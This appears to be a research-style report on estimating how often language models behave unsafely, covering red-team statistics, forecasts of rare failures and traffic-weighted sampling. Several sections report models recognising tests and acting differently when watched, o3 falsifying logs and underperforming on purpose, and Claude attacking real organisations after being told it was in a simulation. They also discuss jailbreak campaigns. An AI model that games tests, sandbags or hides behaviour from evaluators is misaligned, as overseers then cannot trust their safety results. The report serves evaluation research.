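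Steering also has a technical weakness, because it may alter more than the model's awareness of being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons in QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, that were unusually active or inactive when it mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level almost eliminated remarks about tests, and holding more of them also made the model refuse less.

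The model may have refused less for reasons other than no longer suspecting a test. The researchers looked at questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed still cut refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons cut them only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then estimated how much each possible cause contributed to the overall fall in refusals:

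| Possible cause | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| The model no longer wrote about a test | 4% to 10%, possibly zero |
| The same neurons also promote refusal directly | 48% to 57% |
| Weaker unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

About half of the fall therefore came from interfering with refusal itself. If the same is true of Anthropic's models, the steering experiments overstate the effect of awareness. However, Feng and colleagues did this analysis on one model, and the last row gives only an upper limit on what unspoken awareness contributed.

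### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Models can behave better or worse in a test they recognise, depending on what they think it rewards, though most discussion assumes they behave better. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a forum post about 32,170 test runs, reports how models responded when told in their instructions that safety researchers would review their responses. Qwen3-235B became 22 percentage points more likely to refuse harmful requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely. Neither mentioned the review in its reasoning. Opus 4.7 may have taken the announcement as a sign that the request was legitimate and nobody would get hurt. Claude attacked real organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests after being told that it was in a simulation, which fits that explanation.

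*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they are playing along with what the researchers seem to want. In one experiment, strengthening features linked to flattery in a small OpenAI model raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. When a red team gets a model to act out a plot against its developer, the result may partly reflect the model's eagerness to please.

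The o3 results also complicate the usual assumption. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of o3 from late in capabilities training with the version OpenAI released after safety training. In one test, the model had an incentive to falsify a log. In another, it learned that scoring too well would stop its deployment, so it had a reason to underperform on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
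|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

In both tests, metagaming and misbehaviour rose or fell together. This is only a correlation, since safety training changed many things at once. The fall in metagaming in the first row is also hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

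Test awareness is becoming more common, at least in what models write. During the training that improved o3's abilities, the rate at which it mentioned being tested in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment tests. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 5 behaves better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, though the card's summary doesn't establish how much.

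### Human red teamers

Most of this evidence comes from fixed prompts or automated scenarios. Nobody appears to have measured how much evaluation awareness changes the results of human red teaming, in which a person types to the model much as a user would.

The effect could be smaller when a person tests the model in an ordinary chat, since a conversation about a refund has none of the exam-style clues that gave GPT-5.2's tests away. But a model can sometimes still recognise human testers, because they ask for things that few customers want, try again in different words, and often use invented names and dummy accounts. Williams and colleagues found that many of the production conversations their detector wrongly labelled as tests came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

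The rate at which real attackers' conversations look like tests is just as uncertain. The 5.38% of production conversations that looked like tests is an average over all users, nearly all presumably harmless. An attacker who copies a well-known trick from the internet may look exactly like a tester. A developer could check by running the same detector on its red team's transcripts and on hostile production conversations, but outsiders are unlikely to have both.

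### Can a developer correct for it?

One approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant and had a model play the user. This worked well for ordinary coding tasks. When shown one simulated and one real session, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sessions that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real work did.

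Making test scenarios look more realistic may not stop models from recognising them, because the task itself is the clue. Few people have asked a model to do something that would let it sabotage its own replacement, so a well-informed model has good reason to be suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

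Developers could instead discard every run in which the model mentions a test. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, this would lower the refusal rate from 44.7% to 34.7%. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because it still includes runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so, and it leaves out runs in which the model was suspicious of a request that would have looked just as suspicious coming from a criminal.

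Feng and colleagues found that steering a model away from test awareness can also weaken its refusals directly. They tried to correct for this by holding the neurons involved steady while preserving their direct contribution to refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, and the model still rarely mentioned being tested. The method is promising, but outsiders can use it only on models whose internals they can access, and nobody has yet checked whether the corrected refusal rate matches the model's behaviour with real users.

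## What does a clean red-team result prove about rare failures?

Even if a model behaves in a test exactly as it would with real users, a red team can make only a limited number of attempts. If a team sends a model 520 hostile prompts and the grader judges every reply safe, that is good evidence that the model doesn't often fail on prompts like those. It is almost no evidence against a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, because the team would probably have missed it.

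### The rule of three

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer can reasonably rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

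Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it lowers that upper limit to 0.14%.

Even these low ceilings allow many failures when a service has many users. In the earlier example, a service had ten million conversations a day, and 50 in every 100,000 were hostile. At a failure rate of 0.57%, those 5,000 hostile conversations would produce about 29 failures a day, or more than 10,000 a year. The true number could also be zero, and the clean test is consistent with either.

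The multiplication also assumes that attackers send the same sort of requests as the testers. If they don't, the clean test puts no limit on how often attackers succeed.

GPT-5.4 got a perfect score on OpenAI's extremism prompts, but a test that small can't rule out occasional failures. If it had 53 prompts, as later models' scores suggest, the model could still fail on up to 5.5% of similar prompts. So some of its extremist replies in production traffic may have come from messages much like those in the test.

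Prompts are rarely independent either, since testers often write many of them from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%. With 25 per template, they are equivalent to about 153, and the ceiling rises to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

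Readers often can't calculate even a basic upper limit on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine safety reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a ceiling. Kaur asks a different question, which is how far a clean result should move someone who is choosing between two beliefs about a model. Suppose that the model fails on either 0.1% of prompts (*p*ᵤ, the unsafe rate) or 0.05% (*p*ₛ, the safer rate). The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result if the model is the worse one, divided by the chance if it is the better one:

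[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n* = (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result gave no information about which model was tested. The worse model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that the model is the better one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that it is the worse one from 50% to 44%.

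Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single researcher at a security company, so the algebra is worth checking. If the better model never fails, *p*ₛ is zero and the ratio becomes (1 − *p*ᵤ)^*n*. Setting that to 0.05 reproduces the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*. Kaur claims only to put existing mathematics to a new use.

If the team instead sees exactly one failure in *n* prompts, the ratio is (*p*ᵤ/*p*ₛ) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1). The table applies both formulas to someone who starts from even odds, with the better model always failing half as often as the worse one:

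| Worse model's failure rate | Chance that the model is the worse one, after 520 clean prompts | The same chance, after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence about common failures. When failures are rare, it hardly moves the probability from 50%, while a single failure moves it much further. The two results are equally strong evidence when the worse model's failure rate is about 0.133%, or roughly 0.69/*n*. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence.

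Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, noting that at a 1% rate a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. The ratio is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results are evidence for the better model. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure suggests the better one, as the first two rows show. A clean result outweighs a failure that is evidence for the worse model only when the worse model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

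### How many clean prompts would be enough?

The number of prompts required grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Kaur works out two standards. Under the first, a model that fails at the stated rate must have less than a 5% chance of passing. The second is for a regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs a clean result to shift the odds a hundredfold.

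| Failure rate | Clean prompts for under 5% chance of a false pass | Clean prompts to satisfy the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

Existing test sets meet the first standard for failures that happen 1% of the time, but none of the eight meets it at 0.1%. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, no clean result can even halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because hardly anyone has measured those rates. For a danger that might be, Kaur advises developers to state that clean tests can't settle the matter and to say what other evidence they are relying on.

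A stricter grader that also counts borderline replies as failures raises the rate of counted failures, so a test of ordinary size may be large enough to detect them. But the developer then learns about borderline replies, which may not be the harm that matters most.

### Attacks that break every model

Skilled red teamers can get much more evidence from fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio, (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, a ninefold drop. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them for a failure rate of 0.1%.

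Now suppose that the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds. The ratio is 0.1/0.1 for a failed campaign and 0.9/0.9 for a successful one. Both equal 1, so neither result is evidence about which kind of model the team attacked. A high attack success rate on its own is therefore a poor sign of a good test. For example, the 100% rate per behaviour in the public competition could not show which models were safer.

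One caption in Kaur's paper puts the difference in evidence between two kinds of campaign at two orders of magnitude. The figures in the table show a difference of only about five times per campaign, but the argument still holds.

Counting attempts is harder for campaigns than for fixed prompts. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a fresh start, preferably with another tester. Counting the messages as independent trials would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

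A team can estimate *q*₁ by running its procedure on a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models, but that almost none report how often the procedure succeeds against them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because the team also needs a model that it has good reason to call safe. If the model under test recognises the red team and behaves safely as a result, but the deliberately unsafe model does not, the team will overestimate how well the procedure catches unsafe models.

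### Production traffic has a floor too

A developer can also miss rare failures by reading too few ordinary conversations. Take a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day on a service with 10 million conversations a day, yet nine in ten samples of a million conversations would contain no instance of it. The developer would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that deployment simulation would probably miss a failure at this rate, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that the method becomes less precise as events become rarer.

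In practice the floor is higher, because a reviewer can easily overlook something that appears once. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's production conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least 10 times, and allowed for up to 10 new kinds. On those assumptions, the clean audit rules out only new behaviours that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 300 times a day on the service with ten million conversations a day.

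Bigger samples help only with failures that current users can trigger. If a new model gains an ability its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain no request that uses it.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Since nobody can run billions of test prompts, some researchers try to estimate rare failures from small samples. One approach, weighted sampling, oversamples the most likely failures and then corrects for the oversampling. Another is to measure how close the model came to failing and extrapolate from that.

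Extrapolation is possible because a request that a model refuses once may still succeed on another try, as the earlier repeated requests to Llama 2 showed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests with no special attack wording. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each, and failed at least once on 74% when the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

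Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn this variation into a forecast. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a small test and look at how it rises among the riskiest ones. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts and extends the pattern:

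| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it works | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The riskiest in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| The riskiest in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| The riskiest in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| The riskiest in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts is forecast to halve the number of zeros in the odds that the most effective prompt works. Those odds are 1 in 100 million for the 100 prompts tested, 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts, and 1 in 100 for 10,000. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would be expected to include one that works a tenth of the time, even though no prompt in the test had a realistic chance of working.

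Formally, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts that score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast for the riskiest prompt among *n*, *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the highest values in large samples.

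The method assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same population and that the straight line continues far beyond the test. The line is also fitted to only ten scores.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological materials. Using four versions of Anthropic's Claude, they took sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

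The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error, a factor of about 250, and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

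For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This is quick to compute but ignores other phrasings of the same information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled actual replies and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts in that check were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

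The experiments also went no further than 1,000 times the size of the test, well short of real deployments. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts but did not test this. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, whereas their simulated ones did not.

### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on WildChat messages that real people had written and that were marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for the riskiest prompt in all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

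They trace such errors to the two assumptions. The scores may curve away from the straight line, or the test may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model fail. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. If those prompts are unlike the rest, the test results will give no sign of them.

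This may explain why the original forecasts did better. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance from one set of instructions, so the test and the simulated deployment probably contained similar kinds of request. Real users' requests vary more. However, an offensive opening word is a mild failure, and the eleven models were open ones with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how well the method would forecast catastrophic harm from a leading model.

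Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful reply, rather than the chance of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was a much easier test, because the 70% was only a little over twice the size of the 30%, and all the requests were paraphrases of the same 309 originals. A random split would have put versions of nearly every original in both parts.

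A test can easily miss a dangerous wording. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings of that request.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the predicted line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. They worked only with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

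Training and forecasting both need examples of the rare requests they are meant to cover. If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no formula can make up for the missing examples. A red team can search for rare kinds of request, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how often real users would send them.

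## How can the two sources be combined to estimate how often unsafe behaviour occurs?

A developer cannot estimate how often its model misbehaves by adding red-team findings to incidents, because the total depends on how much red teaming it does. Suppose it has 900 findings and 100 incidents for one model. The total of 1,000 would rise to 1,900 if the developer doubled the red team's budget and the team found twice as much, and would fall to 100 if it cancelled the red teaming, even though the model would be the same in both cases.

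Percentages taken from the combined list are just as misleading. If a list of 1,000 entries includes 600 red-team findings and 5 incidents that concern weapons, then 60.5% of the list concerns weapons, mostly because the team's brief was about weapons.

Pooling red-team attempts with ordinary conversations doesn't help either. Suppose the 900 findings came from 4,500 attempts, and the developer also found 10 failures in a random sample of 100,000 conversations. The pooled rate is 910 ÷ 104,500, or about 0.9%. With twice as many attempts and the same success rate, it would be about 1.7%. Neither figure is the failure rate for any group of users.

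### Weighting each rate by its share of traffic

A developer can combine the two rates properly by weighting each one by the share of traffic it describes:

overall rate = (hostile share × failure rate under hostile use) + (remaining share × failure rate under other use).

Red teaming estimates the failure rate under hostile use, and a sample of everyday conversations estimates it under ordinary use. Incident reports give neither rate, because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from. Dividing incidents by total usage, as Trout and colleagues did, shows a trend in the failure rate only if the share of failures that gets recorded stays steady.

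Take the service with ten million conversations a day, and suppose that the model fails in 20% of hostile conversations and 0.01% of the others:

| Hostile share of traffic | Failures from hostile users | Failures from everyone else | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 995 | About 11,000 |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |

The model and both failure rates are the same in each row, but the total differs by a factor of more than five. Hostile users cause about 90% of the failures in the first row and about half in the second.

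The developer could not find out which row it is in by doing more red teaming. If the 20% came from 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17.5% to 22.5% because of chance alone. With a hostile share of 0.5%, the daily total would then be between about 9,700 and 12,200. Ten thousand more attempts would narrow this range, but the total could still be 2,000 if the hostile share is 0.05%.

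A developer can also easily count hostile users twice. A random sample of all traffic already includes them, so its failure rate is the overall rate, not the rate under other use. In the first row, that sample's failure rate would be about 0.11%. Putting 0.11% into the formula as the rate under other use would give 0.21%, nearly double the right answer.

Even if a developer can measure the overall rate directly, the formula helps when the failure is too rare for a random sample to catch, or when the mix of users is about to change, for instance because a new model can do something that attracts criminals. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how common a type of request is. The earlier calculation did this to estimate that difficult harassment requests make up about 0.3% of ChatGPT traffic, but it assumed that the model fails as often on OpenAI's test prompts as on the real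 requests.

### How much traffic is hostile?

No developer appears to have published what share of its production traffic is hostile. Companies mostly publish case studies and counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. In a separate analysis of how attackers use its models, Anthropic counted 13,873 observations of malicious activity. That would be 0.14% of ten million conversations but 0.00014% of ten billion, and one attacker could account for many observations.

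Some researchers have published the share of harmful conversations, but for unusual collections of chats. *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds* (Aharon) examined 13,455 chats that people had made public and reported that 99.06% contained no policy violation, which leaves about 126 that did. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of them. In the formula, using 0.94% as the hostile share would give about 20,000 failures a day, and using 26.78% would give about 536,000.

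Neither percentage accurately measures the share of hostile use. Few people would publish a chat in which they had planned a fraud, so such chats are probably underrepresented in the sample used by Aharon, who works for the AI security company Knostic. The companion-chatbot researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives text a harm score in categories such as sex, violence, harassment and self-harm. Users started most of the harmful exchanges, but someone writing a violent story with a chatbot, or telling it about self-harm, is not attacking anyone.

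Intent is hard to judge from text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on how OpenAI trains its models to handle risky requests, includes a grader that sorts a user's last message into three levels: definitely benign, unclear, and definitely malicious. One example of an unclear message is a request for code to get back into the user's own account, since the same code might open somebody else's. Suppose a grader like this one labelled 0.05% of conversations definitely malicious and another 0.45% unclear. The hostile share could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%, the values in the two rows of the table above.

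Counting every unclear request as hostile, to be on the safe side, makes the group too broad for the 20% failure rate that testers measured. Many of those users would be curious or forgetful people, whom the model would answer without harm. The hostile share and the hostile failure rate have to describe the same people.

A share that one company measures may also not apply to another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, hostile users sometimes use different companies' models at different stages of their work. A fraudster might plan a scheme with one chatbot and use another only to correct the spelling in a letter. The second company would have no reason to count that conversation as hostile.

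### Would real attackers succeed as often as testers?

Even with the right hostile share, the formula gives the wrong total if real attackers succeed more or less often than testers did. Testers' results depend on their brief, their patience and whether the model treats the conversation as a test.

Real attackers may be more inventive than red teams. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found a wider range of tactics in hostile prompts from real users than in several public collections of known attacks. The users' prompts also combined more tactics, on average, than prompts from automated attack methods. A red team that relied on the public collections could therefore underestimate how often unsafe behaviour occurs.

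Many other attackers copy their prompts. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection of ChatGPT transcripts, found that many of its users' jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules) were exact copies of text circulating online. A copied prompt works for nearly everyone until the developer deals with it, and then for hardly anyone. The success rate of real attackers can therefore change within days, and a thousand people who paste the same text provide about as much evidence as one.

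Repeating a request many times can also reverse how models rank. Angell and colleagues sent five open models the same harmful requests thousands of times. With few tries per request, one of Meta's Llama models gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 tries the Llama model gave harmful replies to more.

A tester's wording matters too, because it can hide a failure that another person would find by accident, as the earlier request about xenophobic attitudes showed.

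In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from the research lab Transluce said that once researchers have found contexts in which a model fails, they still need to know how likely those contexts are in the real world. People with access to user data can measure that directly. For everyone else, Transluce is building simulated users, which allow comparisons between models. Tests with simulated users could show that one model fails twice as often as another on the same requests, but not how many real people make those requests.

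A developer has the user data, so it can pick out real conversations that look hostile, check how often the model failed in them, and use that rate in the formula. This is better than borrowing the testers' rate.

### Checking the risky conversations more often

In stratified sampling, the developer divides its traffic into groups, checks more conversations in the groups where it expects unsafe behaviour, and then weights each group's results by its share of traffic. Red-team findings and incident reports help the developer decide which groups are risky. If testers got past the model's rules by asking for fiction, or newspapers reported wrong answers about refunds, the developer can check extra conversations of those kinds. The findings and incidents are not counted in the estimate, so doubling the red-team budget does not inflate it.

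*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) provides a real example of the correction. It looked for security weaknesses in 31,132 "skills", add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. Only 11.5% came with scripts, small programs that the agent can run. The researchers wanted plenty of these, so they made them 40% of the sample they checked by hand. To correct for this, they weighted each skill with a script by 0.115 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.29 and each of the others by 0.885 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.48.

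The weights make a large difference. With invented vulnerability rates of 50% for skills with scripts and 20% for the rest, the raw sample would show 32% vulnerable, but the weighted figure would be about 23%. In the actual study, a gap of 1.2 percentage points remained after weighting, which the researchers attribute to chance and to differences between hand labels and automated ones.

In general, if group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of traffic, and *p̂*ₕ is the failure rate among the *n*ₕ conversations checked in it, then

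estimated overall rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *p̂*ₕ.

The variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, is

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) ÷ *n*ₕ,

where *p*ₕ is the group's true failure rate. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose that 0.1% of traffic looks risky and fails 5% of the time, while the rest fails 0.001% of the time. The true overall rate is 6 per 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain only about one failure, and its standard error would be about 5.5 per 100,000, almost as large as the rate itself. Now suppose the developer checks 10,000 conversations from each group instead:

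| Group | Share of traffic | Failures expected among 10,000 checked | Standard error it contributes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations | 0.1% | 500 | 0.2 |
| The rest | 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The standard error of the overall rate falls only to about 3.2 per 100,000. The developer now knows almost exactly how much the risky conversations contribute, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the other conversations, which it has still hardly observed.

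The result can also look much more precise than it is. Nine times out of ten, the 10,000 ordinary conversations will contain no failures. The estimate will then be about 5 per 100,000, and putting the observed rates into the variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.2, which seems to rule out the true rate of 6. By the rule of three, however, a sample with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 30 per 100,000 among ordinary conversations, so the overall rate could be as high as 35. If the sample does contain one ordinary failure, the estimate jumps to about 15.

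The developer could get a somewhat more precise estimate by dividing the same number of checks differently. The variance is lowest when the number of conversations checked in each group is proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), which here means about 1,300 risky conversations and 18,700 ordinary ones. The standard error is then about 2.4. Oversampling the risky group as heavily as in the table was a mistake if the aim was to estimate an overall rate, although it would be a good way to collect examples to study.

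How much the method helps depends mainly on how well the developer can tell which conversations are risky. If only one in ten million of the conversations not flagged as risky failed, the even split would cut the standard error from about 5 per 100,000 to about 0.4. The gain is smaller in the first version of the example, where screening catches five failures in six, because the remaining sixth is spread across 99.9% of the traffic.

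### Daily estimates at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples posted content rather than chatbot replies, but the statistical problem is the same.

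Instead of dividing posts into two groups, Pinterest gives every post its own chance of selection, in proportion to

(number of views) × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from the software that Pinterest already uses to detect harmful posts. The constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. If a new kind of harmful post had no chance of selection, no weight could make up for its absence. A language model then labels the selected posts, and the calculation divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. The risk score affects which posts are selected but not whether they are judged to break the rules, so the estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its detection software.

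Uneven weights reduce the information in a sample. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² ÷ 10,099, or about 4. The estimate then depends largely on a single item, and it will be wrong if the labelling model got that item wrong.

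As in red teaming, false alarms do the most damage when violations are rare. In the example with two groups, a single one among the 10,000 ordinary conversations would add 10 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than the whole true rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for a faulty grader gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate).

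If a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a measured rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1%. But if the false alarm rate is really 0.15%, the true rate is only about 0.045%. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on how accurately the grader's errors are measured. Dobi and colleagues advise measuring those errors on posts selected by the same weighted method, because a grader may do worse on risky or popular material. When the daily rate suddenly rises, they have the system relabel the same posts and send the positives that most influence the estimate to human experts.

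Pinterest's rates correlate only weakly with the violations that users report and staff confirm, which is further evidence that complaints can't replace a sample of what users saw. Labelling with language models cost less than a tenth as much as human review, which made a daily estimate affordable.

OpenAI could do something similar with conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. This would help with failures too rare for their present method, but they haven't yet tested it on ChatGPT traffic.

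### Making bad replies more likely

A failure can be rare because few people make the request that triggers it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful reply when they do. Oversampling conversations deals mainly with rare requests. In the main 2026 work on rare replies, Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model will ever answer a particular request harmfully.

They start by making an unsafe copy of the model, steering its internal activity away from refusal. The copy gives harmful replies often, so there is plenty to count. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

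estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *k* is the number of replies sampled from the copy, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing reply *x*ᵢ, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the copy's, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 if not. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. For example, suppose 50 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them. The estimate is (50 ÷ 500) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had instead sampled 500 replies from the original model, they would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

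The copy must not differ too much from the original. If it complies with harmful requests too readily, it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, and these get almost no weight and so provide little information. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the start of a reply and the original finish it. They search automatically for the settings that keep the error small. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

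The researchers also tried the method on innocent but leading questions, to see how often two models would flatter the user or make something up. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was greatest where the bad replies were rarest. This matters for ordinary use, where most people aren't asking for anything harmful. However, the researchers used only 20 questions for each kind of failure, and they picked ones that invite it.

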